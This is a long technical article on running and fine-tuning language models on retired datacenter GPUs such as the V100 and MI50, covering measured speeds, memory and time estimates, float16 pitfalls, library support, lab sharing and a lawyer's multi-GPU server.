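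Multiplying a dense model's reported generation speed by its size in gigabytes gives the bandwidth that a single answer would need. If the result exceeds the cards' combined bandwidth, as it does for the 285 tokens a second that Downing reports for the Lenovo machine, the figure reflects several simultaneous requests, speculative decoding or a mistake. The wording can also help explain a figure. Downing's speed for the lawyer's twelve-card server, up to 184 tokens a second on code, is a maximum on text that suits speculative decoding.

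### Four measured machines

The table gives the main results for machines with one, two, three and eight retired cards. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Machine | Model | Bits | Context (tokens) | Requests at once | Prompt speed (tokens/s) | Generation speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One V100 32 GB | Qwen 3.8 27B | – | Short | 1 | 50 (doubtful) | 45 |
| The same | Qwen 3.8 27B | – | About 77,000 | 1 | – | 24–30 |
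| Two MI50 32 GB | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 16 | Short | 1 | – | 31 |
| Eight MI50 32 GB | MiniMax-M2.1 | 4 | 30,000 | – | 3,000 | 26.8 |
| Eight MI50 32 GB | GLM 4.7 | 4 | 30,000 | – | 3,000 (doubtful) | 15.6 |
| Three V100 | Qwen 3.6 35B | – | – | – | – | About 100 |

**One V100.** Lon.TV doesn't give the number of bits per parameter, but the speed sets an upper limit. Without speculative decoding, a card with 900 GB/s of memory bandwidth running at 45 tokens a second can read at most 20 GB per token, or 5.9 bits per parameter. The model was most likely a four-bit version, which would need about 24 GB with a context of 96,000 tokens. If so, the V100 generates text as fast as Bartlett's RTX 3090, which has nearly the same bandwidth.

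Long text slows the card more than bandwidth alone explains. At 77,000 tokens, the cache is about 5 GB. Reading it should add less than six milliseconds per token, which would leave the card at 36 tokens a second. The measured speed is 24 to 30 tokens a second, which is consistent with Dürrmeier and Lerner's finding that attention code uses GPUs poorly.

A prompt speed of 50 tokens a second can't be typical of this card. At that rate, processing 77,000 tokens would take over 25 minutes, and the same V100 processed 1,100 tokens a second with a mixture-of-experts model. The figure may come from a short follow-up question asked after the card had already processed the document, since fixed delays lower the measured speed of very short prompts.

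Novak's *Cheap LLM server with 64 GB of VRAM* describes a machine with two MI50 cards at about €200 each, a €16 Xeon processor and an old motherboard. Novak puts the total at about €620. The listed parts add up to €721, but Novak already owned the system memory, whose price roughly accounts for the difference. The drive and case are extra.

The 16-bit model takes 61 GB, almost all the VRAM, and ran at 31 tokens a second. A four-bit version would fit on one card and probably run at least twice as fast. Novak's results for a seven-billion-parameter model are typical. Going from 16 bits to four made the file 3.5 times smaller and raised generation speed from 32 to 72 tokens a second.

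Novak chose the motherboard for its two full 16-lane slots, after hearing that fewer lanes slow generation. The extra lanes were probably unnecessary for Ollama, which divides models by layers, but they are useful for vLLM, which Novak also set up with tensor parallelism. The computer sleeps when idle, and a small program on another machine wakes it in about eight seconds when a request arrives. Any loaded model must be unloaded from VRAM before the computer sleeps, because sleep mode copies the VRAM into ordinary memory and the computer has only 32 GB.

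AI-RADAR's *LLM Inference* reports running the two large models in the table on eight MI50s with the gfx906 version of vLLM. MiniMax-M2.1 has about 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and GLM 4.7 has 355 billion, with 32 billion active. Contexts could reach 196,608 tokens for MiniMax and 95,000 for GLM. The eight cards cost $880 at early 2025 prices, but would have cost over €3,000 by that December.

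The generation speeds are believable. At four bits, generating each token with GLM 4.7 requires reading about 16 GB, so one MI50 would have enough memory bandwidth for 64 tokens a second if the model fit on it. Eight cards reached a quarter of that speed, which suggests that communication between them takes up much of the time.

GLM's prompt speed is much harder to believe. Processing 3,000 tokens a second with 32 billion active parameters takes 192 trillion operations a second, 90% of the eight cards' combined rated peak, before counting attention. MiniMax would need 60 trillion, which is possible. Perhaps the machine had already processed part of the GLM prompt, or someone copied one model's figure to the other.

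In the MiniMax M3 test, eight cards read a 1,000-token prompt at about 1,000 tokens a second. But when the tester sent two requests of 10,000 tokens each, the first word took an average of 73.6 seconds to appear. The two 1,000-token answers came at a combined 7.15 tokens a second, waiting time included, so the job took nearly five minutes. Sixteen cards did no better, reading a 16,000-token prompt at 135 tokens a second, which took about two minutes. AI-RADAR blames the old PCIe connections as well as the cards' weak arithmetic. The machine could summarize documents overnight, but it is too slow for a coding agent that has to read new files at every step.

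**Three V100s against a Mac.** The machine Downing describes cost $1,042 in total, so its three V100s almost certainly have 16 GB each. Two of them could hold Qwen 3.6 35B at four bits with its full context, so the third leaves room for a more accurate version of the model. About 100 tokens a second is plausible for a single request, since InsiderLLM got 173 with the same model on an RTX 3090.

The $5,399 M5 Max Mac Studio, which the V100s overtook at about 64,000 tokens, probably slows down as its context fills. RigBase's *Apple M2 Ultra 60-core 64GB (oMLX, MLX 4-bit)* (2026) lists an older Mac at 94 to 101 tokens a second with this model, falling to 73 at 64,000 tokens. Dividing the model by layers gives the three V100s a further advantage with long prompts, because all three can work on different chunks of the prompt at once. For someone who mostly asks short questions, the Mac is as fast,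 much quieter and needs no assembly, so the V100s' main advantage is their price.

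## Fine-tuning on old cards

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a particular job. A firm might want an assistant that knows its field or a classifier that sorts incoming letters, and a university group might want a model that can write a language with few speakers. Training takes more memory than running a model and far more arithmetic, and the old cards are weakest at arithmetic. A single V100 can still fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model if most of the parameters stay frozen.

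### What has to fit in memory

Training repeats one step hundreds or thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of examples, and the program calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse to find each parameter's gradient, or how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter.

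For an eight-billion-parameter model, the 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier add up like this:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Second copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 128 GB |

The 32-bit copy is needed because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The activations, which are intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take up memory beyond the 128 GB, so even four 32 GB V100s don't have enough.

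LoRA avoids most of this by freezing the model. Next to a frozen matrix *W* it places two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, and trains only those. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where the rank *r* is the width of the narrow matrices and *α* sets how strongly they count. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 16 its *A* and *B* have only 131,072 between them. For the whole of Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters come to 42 million parameters, and even at 16 bytes each they take less than 0.7 GB. The frozen model still takes 16 GB, or about 15 GiB in the units that the user guide for the British supercomputer Isambard uses. QLoRA also quantizes the frozen model to four bits, which cuts it to about 5 GB.

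Unsloth, a free library for fine-tuning, publishes minimum memory figures for both methods. The table combines them with the calculation above.

| Method | Memory for an 8B model | Single cards with enough memory | Largest model on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB plus activations | None | About 1.5B |
| LoRA | 22 GB | P40 (just), MI60, 32 GB V100 and MI50 | 11B |
| QLoRA | 6 GB | All five designs | 40B |

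These minimums apply to small batches and short texts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, budgets 10 to 12 GB for QLoRA on a nine-billion-parameter model. The model takes about 5 GB, the adapters 0.5 GB, the optimizer 1 to 2 GB and the activations 3 to 5 GB. A 16 GB card is therefore enough for a model of this size, but not by a wide margin.

A small model can also fill a card. *Lotus* (2026) describes training small language models on V100s to interpret time series. The version based on Google's Gemma 3 270M ran 16 examples at a time on each card and peaked at 31.3 GB of memory, twice as much as the version based on the 1B model, which ran eight. At every position in the text, the last layer produces a score for each of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, so the scores for one 2,048-token example take 2.1 GB in 32-bit form.

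When memory runs out, the first remedy is to use smaller batches. The program can add up the gradients from several small batches before it updates the model's weights, which gives almost the same result as one large batch. Gradient checkpointing saves more memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which makes training slower.

### Estimating the time

A common rule puts the arithmetic for training at

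$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, counted again for each pass over the data. Each parameter costs two operations per token in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it costs two more to carry the gradient to the layer below and two for the parameter's own gradient. Ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, through an eight-billion-parameter model therefore take 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

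No card reaches its rated speed, so the table gives the time at a quarter and half of that speed. The P40's figures are for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Card | Rated speed (trillion operations/s) | Time at 25% | Time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (module) | 125 | 4.3 hours | 2.1 hours |
| MI50 | 26.8 | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| P100 | 18.7 | 29 hours | 14 hours |
| P40 | 12 | 44 hours | 22 hours |

25% is the safer assumption for the V100 because its tensor cores are hard to keep supplied with data. The P40's plain 32-bit units are easier to keep busy, so about a day is realistic if the software is good.

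Without gradient checkpointing, the rule overstates the work for LoRA. Frozen parameters don't need gradients of their own, so the total falls to about 4*ND*, and the V100's time falls from 4.3 hours to 2.8. Checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which brings the total back to about 6*ND*. Most people with a 16 GB card need checkpointing, so the rule is a good guide for them.

In measured runs, LoRA cuts training time by less than a third. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), a classifier that recognizes physical activities took 2,772 seconds to train in full, 2,505 with LoRA and 2,598 with QLoRA. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) found that LoRA was sometimes slower than full fine-tuning on an A100, because the adapters add many small operations that use a GPU inefficiently. The reason to choose LoRA on an old card is that it reduces memory use, though it may also save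 some time.

Two runs on newer cards give a rough check on the assumed 25%. *Train the Trainers* (2026) reports a LoRA run of 5.65 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 494 seconds on an A100, or 37% of that card's rated 312 trillion operations a second. If that count assumed six operations per parameter where LoRA needed only four, the true share was about 24%. A V100 may do worse because it can't use FlashAttention. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured 628 tokens a second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060, a small gaming card. At the same number of operations per second, the ten-million-token job would take nearly a day, so a V100 would still be faster at even 10% of its rated speed.

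### When 16 bits are too few

Most people now train in bfloat16, which these cards lack. In float16, training can go wrong at both ends of the narrower range.

In FP16, gradients below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ become zero, and the model stops learning from them. The standard fix is loss scaling. As *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by it before updating the parameters. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the step and lowers the factor. After a number of steps without overflow, it raises the factor again. PyTorch does all this automatically, and the skipped steps usually have little effect on training.

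Loss scaling can't prevent float16 activations above 65,504 from overflowing, because the overflow happens in the forward pass, before there is any loss to scale. *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (Daniel and Michael, 2025) documented this on V100 and T4 cards. Activations in all the Gemma 3 models plotted, from 1B to 27B, exceeded the limit, and training in float16 produced infinities. Using 32 bits throughout would have prevented this, but Daniel and Michael estimated that it would make matrix multiplication four to ten times slower. The V100's data sheet suggests a slowdown of about eight times.

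As a compromise, Unsloth stores activations in bfloat16, a format that any card can hold in memory even if it can't calculate in it directly. Unsloth converts the activations to float16 for matrix multiplications, so that the tensor cores can perform them, and uses 32 bits for everything else.

The same fault came back with Gemma 4. In *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability* (danielhanchen, 2026), a float16 run crashed at its second step while a bfloat16 run was fine. The programmer traced the overflow to the multiplication of two large intermediate results in each layer. Doing this multiplication in 32 bits and capping the result at 65,280 stopped the crash and made a 100-step run only 0.3% longer. The test ran on a new B200, so the slowdown on a V100 could differ, but it should be small because the compute-heavy matrix multiplications stay in float16.

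Float16 doesn't always cause trouble. The V100 runs in *Lotus* included two Gemma 3 models and used ordinary mixed precision with loss scaling. Mixed precision keeps some steps in 32 bits, which may have been enough to prevent overflow. The first hundred steps of training on a V100 are still worth watching, since the usual sign of overflow is a loss that turns into "NaN" (not a number) or infinity. The easy way to avoid the problem is to use an older base model or one with a known fix.

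### Which libraries still accept the cards

| Library | P40 and P100 | V100 | MI50 and MI60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ready-made | Up to 2.14 | Up to 2.14 | From volunteers |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | Yes | Yes, with a catch on Windows | Not in the ready-made packages |
| Unsloth | Below the stated minimum | Yes, the oldest listed | Not listed |
| FlashAttention 2, official | No | No | No |

bitsandbytes supplies the 4-bit format and the memory-saving 8-bit optimizers that most QLoRA programs use. According to bitsandbytes' *Installation Guide*, both work on Pascal cards and newer. The package for CUDA 12.6 on Linux contains code for Pascal and Volta, which suits PyTorch 2.14. On Windows, the same package leaves out Volta, so a V100 owner there has to compile the library or go back to PyTorch 2.10 with CUDA 12.8. Linux is the better choice for this as well.

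Unsloth lists the V100's generation as its minimum, though it says the Pascal gaming cards GTX 1070 and 1080 also work, but slowly. Its graphical version, Unsloth Studio, lists only the RTX 30 series and newer for training on Nvidia cards, so V100 owners have to use the Python library. PyTorch has its own memory-saving attention code that runs on older Nvidia cards, which makes the lack of FlashAttention less serious.

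On a P40, the option `bnb_4bit_compute_dtype`, which sets the format bitsandbytes calculates in, should be float32. If the card actually did the ten-million-token job in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need at least 29 days.

The MI50 is the hardest of these cards to train on. The prebuilt AMD packages of bitsandbytes start with the MI100, and *Fine-tuning LLMs on AMD GPUs with Unsloth Guide* lists newer Radeon cards and data-center GPUs such as the MI300X. An owner can try compiling bitsandbytes for the MI50's gfx906 architecture, or train without it. The hobbyist csabakecskemeti couldn't get bitsandbytes to work on an MI100 in early 2025 and ran LoRA on the unquantized model instead. A 32 GB MI50 has enough memory to do the same with an eight-billion-parameter model.

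Another option is to avoid PyTorch. Tether AI Research's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) adds LoRA training to llama.cpp, which already runs well on the P40 and the MI50. The framework targets consumer hardware from several makers, and it is unclear whether it trains at a useful speed on a card from 2016 or 2018.

### What people have trained

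Timed fine-tuning runs on retired cards are rare. Most published results are for running models. For the P40 and MI50 in particular, people have published many generation speeds but hardly any training times.

The most useful measurement is for the P100. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) used QLoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B to advise students who want to study abroad. One pass over 2,274 conversations took 5 hours and 47 minutes on a P100 in a free cloud service. Memory use peaked at 15.9 GB, which is almost all of the card's memory and three times Unsloth's minimum for a model of this size. Hosen used Unsloth for this run, so its stated minimum doesn't rule out the P100.

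The program cut conversations off at 2,048 tokens, so the pass covered at most 4.7 million tokens. At that rate, ten million tokens would take at least 12 hours, or about 25 if the average conversation was half the maximum length. That is within the range in the time table, probably toward the slow end.

Hosen then moved to a T4, which was about twice as fast as the P100 and did two more passes in 5 hours and 26 minutes. The T4 has less than half the P100's memory bandwidth but has tensor cores, so arithmetic speed matters much more in fine-tuning than in generating text. The V100 has about twice the T4's rated tensor speed and nearly three times its bandwidth, so it should finish a pass in well under the T4's 2 hours and 43 minutes.

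Hosen moved only the adapter, a file of about 100 MB, between the two cards and restarted the optimizer from scratch. This is a good habit on an old machine too, because if a card stops working overnight, its owner can continue from the last saved adapter, on a different card if necessary.

The fine-tuned adviser was worse than the original model. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, another AI model rated the original better on 46% and the fine-tuned version better on 18%. Hosen also found four confident factual errors in the fine-tuned model's answers, on subjects such as scholarships and healthcare, and none in the original's. All four were already in the training conversations, which Google's Gemini had generated and nobody had checked. For a firm that wants a domain assistant, checking the examples is likely to take longer than the training, and giving the model the right documents may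 work better than fine-tuning.

Panth and Maiti (2026), in *TharuChat*, had more success teaching a three-billion-parameter Llama model Tharu, a language spoken by about 1.7 million people in Nepal and India. They fine-tuned it on a single T4 using LoRA in float16, updating the weights after every eight batches of two examples. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among (lower is better), fell from more than 88 to 6.42 with 779 training examples, and to 2.88 with 3,116. Gemini generated most of this data too, although people corrected it, so part of the improvement may be the model learning Gemini's version of Tharu. The model still mixes dialects and slips into Hindi.

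For Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, the choice of base model mattered most. In *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khavbullina (2026) reached a perplexity of 3.79 with QLoRA on Mistral 7B and 129.55 with a DeepSeek model of the same size at a lower rank. They suspect that DeepSeek's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, handles Bashkir letters badly. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 medium gave the best score, 3.34, but that model often switched to English in its output. Scores from different tokenizers aren't really comparable, because each token is easier to predict when words are split into tiny pieces. Having someone who speaks the language read a few dozen test sentences is a better way to choose a model.

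GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, so full fine-tuning needs under 6 GB plus activations and fits on any of the old cards. LoRA did much worse on the same model, at 5.93. For a classifier or another narrow task, fully training a small model is often the simplest use of a retired card.

V100s can also train for long periods. *Lotus* reports runs of up to ten days on servers with four V100s, with a complete copy of a small model on each card.

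### Why pretraining stays out of reach

Pretraining builds a model from nothing, and the amount of text is what puts it beyond these machines. Daniel and Michael list how many tokens Google used for each size of Gemma 3. Applying the 6*ND* rule, with every V100 at 25% of its rated speed, gives these times:

| Model | Training tokens | One V100 | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | 12 years | 5 weeks |
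| 4B | 4 trillion | 97 years | 9 months |
| 12B | 12 trillion | 880 years | 7 years |
| 27B | 14 trillion | 2,300 years | 18 years |

In theory, a 128-card machine could train the smallest model but not the 27B one. Academic groups that pretrain on modest hardware also keep to small models. Training the 27B model takes 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

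The times for 128 cards assume that the cards never wait for each other. In the simplest arrangement, every card has a copy of the model and works on different text, and the cards average their gradients after each step. For the 4B model, each card would send about 16 GB per step. The machine that Cao and colleagues built has one 100-gigabit network link for every two V100s, so sending that much could take up to 2.6 seconds, compared with about six seconds of computing for a step of a million tokens. Over ordinary gigabit Ethernet, it would take more than two minutes. The 4B model's 64 GB of data structures for training also don't fit on a 16 GB card, so the cards would have to divide them and exchange even more data.

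Cao and colleagues avoided such traffic between cards by building their machine to run models, which it splits by layer. LoRA also reduces it, because the cards exchange gradients only for the adapters, less than 0.2 GB per step for an eight-billion-parameter model.

Failures also hurt pretraining more than other work. When one card fails during pretraining, all the cards stop and return to the last saved state, whereas if a card fails while serving users, the others can take over its requests. If each card failed once every two years on average, a 128-card machine would have a failure about every six days, or nearly 50 during the nine months of the 4B run. Cao and colleagues expect used GPUs to fail more often than new ones, so they stress-tested theirs and kept 10% extra.

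A worn card can also keep running but give wrong results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that permanent GPU faults can damage a model even when the loss curve looks normal. Float16 is vulnerable because one wrong bit in the exponent can change a number enormously. Skipping any step whose loss is infinite or not a number prevented many crashes, but smaller errors got through and accumulated. Someone who suspects such errors after a four-hour fine-tuning job can repeat the job on another card and compare the results, which isn't an option after nine months of pretraining.

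## Sharing old cards in university labs and small firms

In a university lab or a small firm, several people want the cards at once, and some of them work with data that colleagues shouldn't see. Someone who works alone can leave a fine-tuning job running overnight and use the same card for chat in the morning.

### What academic researchers have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Respondents usually had one to eight GPUs per experiment, typically for days and at best for weeks. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Price helps explain this, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. GPU access was similarly limited in a 2023 survey, where 62% of respondents had fewer than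 eight.

These numbers are out of date. Only 10% of the respondents in 2024 could use an H100, and that share has surely grown. The percentages are also rough, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels.

The complaints have probably dated less. Two thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for a GPU, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. For a department like that, a $3,500 machine with four V100s would be a substantial addition. Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, all of which a V100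 can do.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long pretraining would take on such hardware, by timing a few training steps and multiplying. Their main example is Pythia-1B, a small open model that took its developers three days to train on 64 GPUs. They estimated that four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings they found. Two RTX 3090s would need more than 100 days.

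The 18-day figure looks too short. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule (6 × parameters × tokens). To finish in 18 days, each A100 would have to run at 93% of its rated speed, and the estimate for the RTX 3090s implies more than 100%. The 41-day figure implies about 41% of rated speed, which is realistic for a well-run job. Four V100s at a quarter of their rated speed would need about five and a half months to train the same model, but four weeks for the 160-million-parameter version.

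### V100s that universities have kept

Universities bought many of their V100s new and have kept them. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,241 GPUs at eight universities and the national research agency CSIRO, as of October 2024. The University of Sydney's cluster had 108 GPUs, all V100s. The cluster's processors were eight years old on average, and its working storage was full. About 20 of Melbourne's 408 GPUs (5%) were V100s. Four other universities also had V100s, and two of those, Western Australia and Swinburne, still ran P100s.

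The newer clusters used A100s for most work and kept their V100s for jobs that don't need recent features. A university that has already paid for the card, the server and the cooling gains less by selling a 16 GB module for $50 than by letting a student use it for another year.

Tübingen ML Cloud, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, added the V100's specifications to its user guide in July 2026, nine years after the card's launch. The page doesn't give the number of V100s in the fleet.

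### Labs that buy or receive used cards

There is much less evidence about labs that buy retired cards or get them as gifts. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) lists the V100 among the cheaper GPUs that American research groups own and share among their members. Grants to individual professors usually pay for these machines. But the report doesn't separate cards bought new in 2018 from cards bought on eBay or handed down by a computing center.

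*The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible*, an anonymous and unverified guide, mentions a 16-GPU prototype that the Chinese board maker 1CATai built for a university. It doesn't name the university or cite a source. The best documented large machine made from used cards is the 128-GPU cluster described by Cao and colleagues, some of whom work for the firm Quettaflop AI.

The practice may well be more common than this scant evidence suggests, because research papers normally list "four V100s" without explaining where they came from. University purchasing rules probably make it less common, since they tend to favor suppliers who offer invoices and warranties. Old supercomputers are another possible source. Summit and Sierra, two machines at US Department of Energy laboratories, used V100s, and the guide advises hobbyists to watch for batches of 32 GB modules from such laboratories. It is unclear whether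 any reach university labs.

A lab has good reasons to want its own cards, even old ones. Gil and Jha report that students can rely on their own group's machine to finish their work and graduate on time, whereas a campus cluster's queue is often slow and inflexible. Some groups pool their machines and agree on who gets priority before which conference. But graduate students end up as system administrators, replacing failed parts and updating libraries when they should be doing research. Retired cards add to this work because their software needs more care.

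### Setting up the queue

The simplest way to share cards is a message in a group chat, such as "I'm using GPU 2 until Friday". This works for three or four people who trust one another. It fails when someone forgets to release a card, or when two people start jobs on the same card and both jobs run out of memory.

Labs can share cards using Slurm, the free job scheduler that most university clusters use. A user submits a script that states how many GPUs the job needs, of which type and for how long. Slurm starts the job when suitable cards become free and can hide the other cards from that job. It can also stop a job that exceeds its time limit and lower the priority of people who have recently used a lot of computing time. A lab can install Slurm even on a single computer.

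Pooling cards in one queue shortens the wait considerably. If jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait for a single card is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, s$$

where *s* is the average length of a job and *ρ* is the share of the time that the card is busy. With fine-tuning jobs of 4.3 hours (the earlier estimate for ten million tokens on a V100) and a card that is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 39 hours. If four students each have a card of their own, all four wait that long, even when a neighbor's card is idle. With the four cards in one queue, the standard formula for several servers gives about eight and a half hours for the same amount of work.

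By the same formula, waits grow sharply as the cards get busier before a deadline. At 70% use, the average wait for the four pooled cards is only an hour and a half. Moving small jobs from a busy cluster to a few retired cards can therefore shorten waits for everyone, including people who never use the old cards.

### Matching jobs to cards

A lab that has bought cards over several years will have a mixture of generations. The aim is to send each job to the oldest card that can do it well. In Slurm, users can request one V100 with the option `--gres=gpu:v100:1` if the administrator has labeled the cards by type.

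| Job | Suitable card | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling or summarizing short texts overnight | P40, MI50 or V100 | Speed hardly matters |
| Chat for the whole group | 32 GB V100 | Memory for several conversations |
| QLoRA on a model of up to 8B | V100 | Tensor cores |
| Reading very long documents | RTX 3090 or newer | Prompt processing |
| Training in bfloat16, or code that needs FlashAttention 2 | RTX 3090 or newer | Not available on the old cards |

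Without such rules, a user whose program needs bfloat16 may wait a day for a V100 and then see the job fail in its first minute. A test queue that limits jobs to about 10 minutes catches most of these failures early.

Software versions cause similar trouble. One user may need PyTorch 2.14 for a V100 while a colleague with a newer card needs 2.15. The lab can keep one container image for each card generation in a shared, read-only folder and have the job script choose the right one. Apptainer, a container program common on university clusters, lets people run these images without administrator rights. Docker is riskier on a shared machine because anyone who can start Docker containers freely can usually take control of the whole computer.

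Sharing one card between several jobs is harder. Nvidia's feature for dividing a GPU into separate smaller ones began with the A100. On a V100, several programs can run side by side, but they compete for memory and a crash in one can bring down the others, so it is safer to run one training job per card.

When several people use the same model, the program loads the parameters once and needs extra memory only for each conversation. With Qwen 3.6 27B, eight conversations of 16,000 tokens each would need 8.4 GB of key-value cache. Adding the four-bit model and a gigabyte of working memory brings the total to about 26 GB, which fits on one 32 GB V100. A small firm can therefore often manage with a single model server and no job queue.

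### Power and heat in an office

Office wiring can limit how many cards a machine can run. An American 15-amp circuit can deliver 1,800 watts, but the usual safety rule allows only 1,440 for equipment that runs continuously. The *Homelab Bible* estimates that four V100s and their computer draw about 1,450 watts at full power, slightly over that limit, and 850 if the owner limits each card to 150 watts. By the same estimate, eight cards in one computer need about 1,500 watts with the 150-watt limit and 2,700 at full power, so they need two circuits either way. Twelve need about 2,150 watts with the limit and 3,950 at full power. Two sockets on the same wall usually share a breaker, so they usually count as one circuit.

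Limiting power to 150 watts slows generation by 20% to 30%, according to the guide. That estimate seems pessimistic, as Hardware Haven's V100 lost only 12% of its speed at 100 watts. A lab that mostly fine-tunes will lose more, because training keeps the arithmetic units busy.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Twelve cards at 150 watts each, plus the computer, warm a room about as much as one and a half portable heaters running all day, all year. An ordinary office needs extra air conditioning, and the fan noise makes it a poor place to work. A storage room keeps the noise away from people but needs ventilation.

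### Accounts and confidential data

Each user should have a separate account, even in a firm of three people. With one shared login, nobody can tell who deleted a file, and everyone can read everyone else's files. When someone leaves, removing one account is easier than changing a password that everyone uses.

Prompts need protecting as well as files. They can remain in the model server's logs and memory, and in a law firm they could come from a case that some colleagues aren't allowed to see. The firm should encrypt the disks, turn off prompt logging or restrict who can read the logs, and include the model server in its rules on who may work on which case. If two groups must be kept strictly apart, two cheap machines are safer than one shared machine.

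Backups need the same protection, because an unencrypted copy on someone's external drive exposes the data despite the other precautions. A lab with patient records or other sensitive data may also need its university's approval for the machine, which will be harder to get once the card's driver no longer receives security fixes.

### A lawyer's server

The best documented small firm with retired cards is the law practice mentioned earlier. Its owner, a South Carolina trial lawyer who wants case files to stay in the office, builds the machine personally and posts about it on Reddit.

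The project probably began earlier in 2026. AI Productivity's *A Lawyer Built a 10-GPU AI Server to Automate His Law Firm* describes a South Carolina lawyer with an 11-year-old solo practice, who is almost certainly the same person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had impressed and frightened the lawyer, who then spent months building a server with ten V100s while still running cases. The server was meant for paralegal work such as reviewing documents, drafting routine letters and organizing files. So far, the lawyer said, "I've probably wasted more time than I gained".

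Tokenfeed's *a lawyer built a 12 gpu cluster to draft his own replacement* describes what may be the next stage. The article reads as if a machine wrote it, and the builder may not be the lawyer it describes, so its details may be unreliable. It reports that the lawyer switched from vLLM to llama.cpp because the V100 couldn't run the code that newer quantization formats need. On four V100s, dense models of 27 to 32 billion parameters generated 20 to 28 tokens a second, below the 40 that the lawyer considered usable. A 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion active parameters reached 50. Those results fit what other owners have measured.

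By November the server had eight 32 GB V100s on two boards. According to PC Format's *Prawnik zbudował prywatny serwer AI z ośmioma procesorami graficznymi Nvidia V100* (2026), NVLink joins the four cards on each board, but the boards can communicate with each other only over PCIe. Each board therefore works as a fast 128 GB unit with a much slower connection to the other. Four switch cards and server cables connect the boards to the computer.

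The machine runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open-weight mixture-of-experts model, with all its experts in GPU memory. PC Format reports a context length of 524,000 tokens, or nearly 400,000 words. A large case file would fit, but these cards would take a long time to process that much text.

The lawyer changed the server twice within two weeks. The dates in the table are those of the Tom's Hardware reports, and the speeds are in tokens per second.

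| | 9 November | 14 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100s | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Their total memory | 256 GB | 256 GB | 384 GB |
| Precision | Mostly 2-bit | About 80% at 4-bit | Every expert at 4-bit |
| Speed on program code | 160–215 | 150–180 | Up to 184 |
| Speed on legal drafting | – | 86–106 | – |

Most of the extra hardware was meant to improve accuracy, which matters more than speed in legal work. The second version added 1 TB of ordinary memory and an RTX 3090, and the third added four more V100s. Nvidia designed the format, NVFP4, for its newest cards, so on a V100 it saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

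HardverFokusz's *Brutális AI-szervert épített egy amerikai ügyvéd* (2026) reports that the model's KL divergence fell to 0.079 nats after the first upgrade. This presumably measures how far the compressed model's probabilities are from the original's, with zero meaning that the two always agree. At 0.079, the compressed model gives the original's most likely words about 92% of the probability that the original gives them, as a geometric average. This is a good sign that compression lost little, but it doesn't measure whether the legal arguments are right.

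The same article gives the speed on legal drafting, which matters more to this firm than the figure for code in the headlines. Legal drafting runs at a little under 60% of the speed on code, probably because legal prose is harder to predict and speculative decoding helps less. That is still fast enough, since a 3,000-word brief would take 38 to 47 seconds to write and the lawyer would need far longer to check it.

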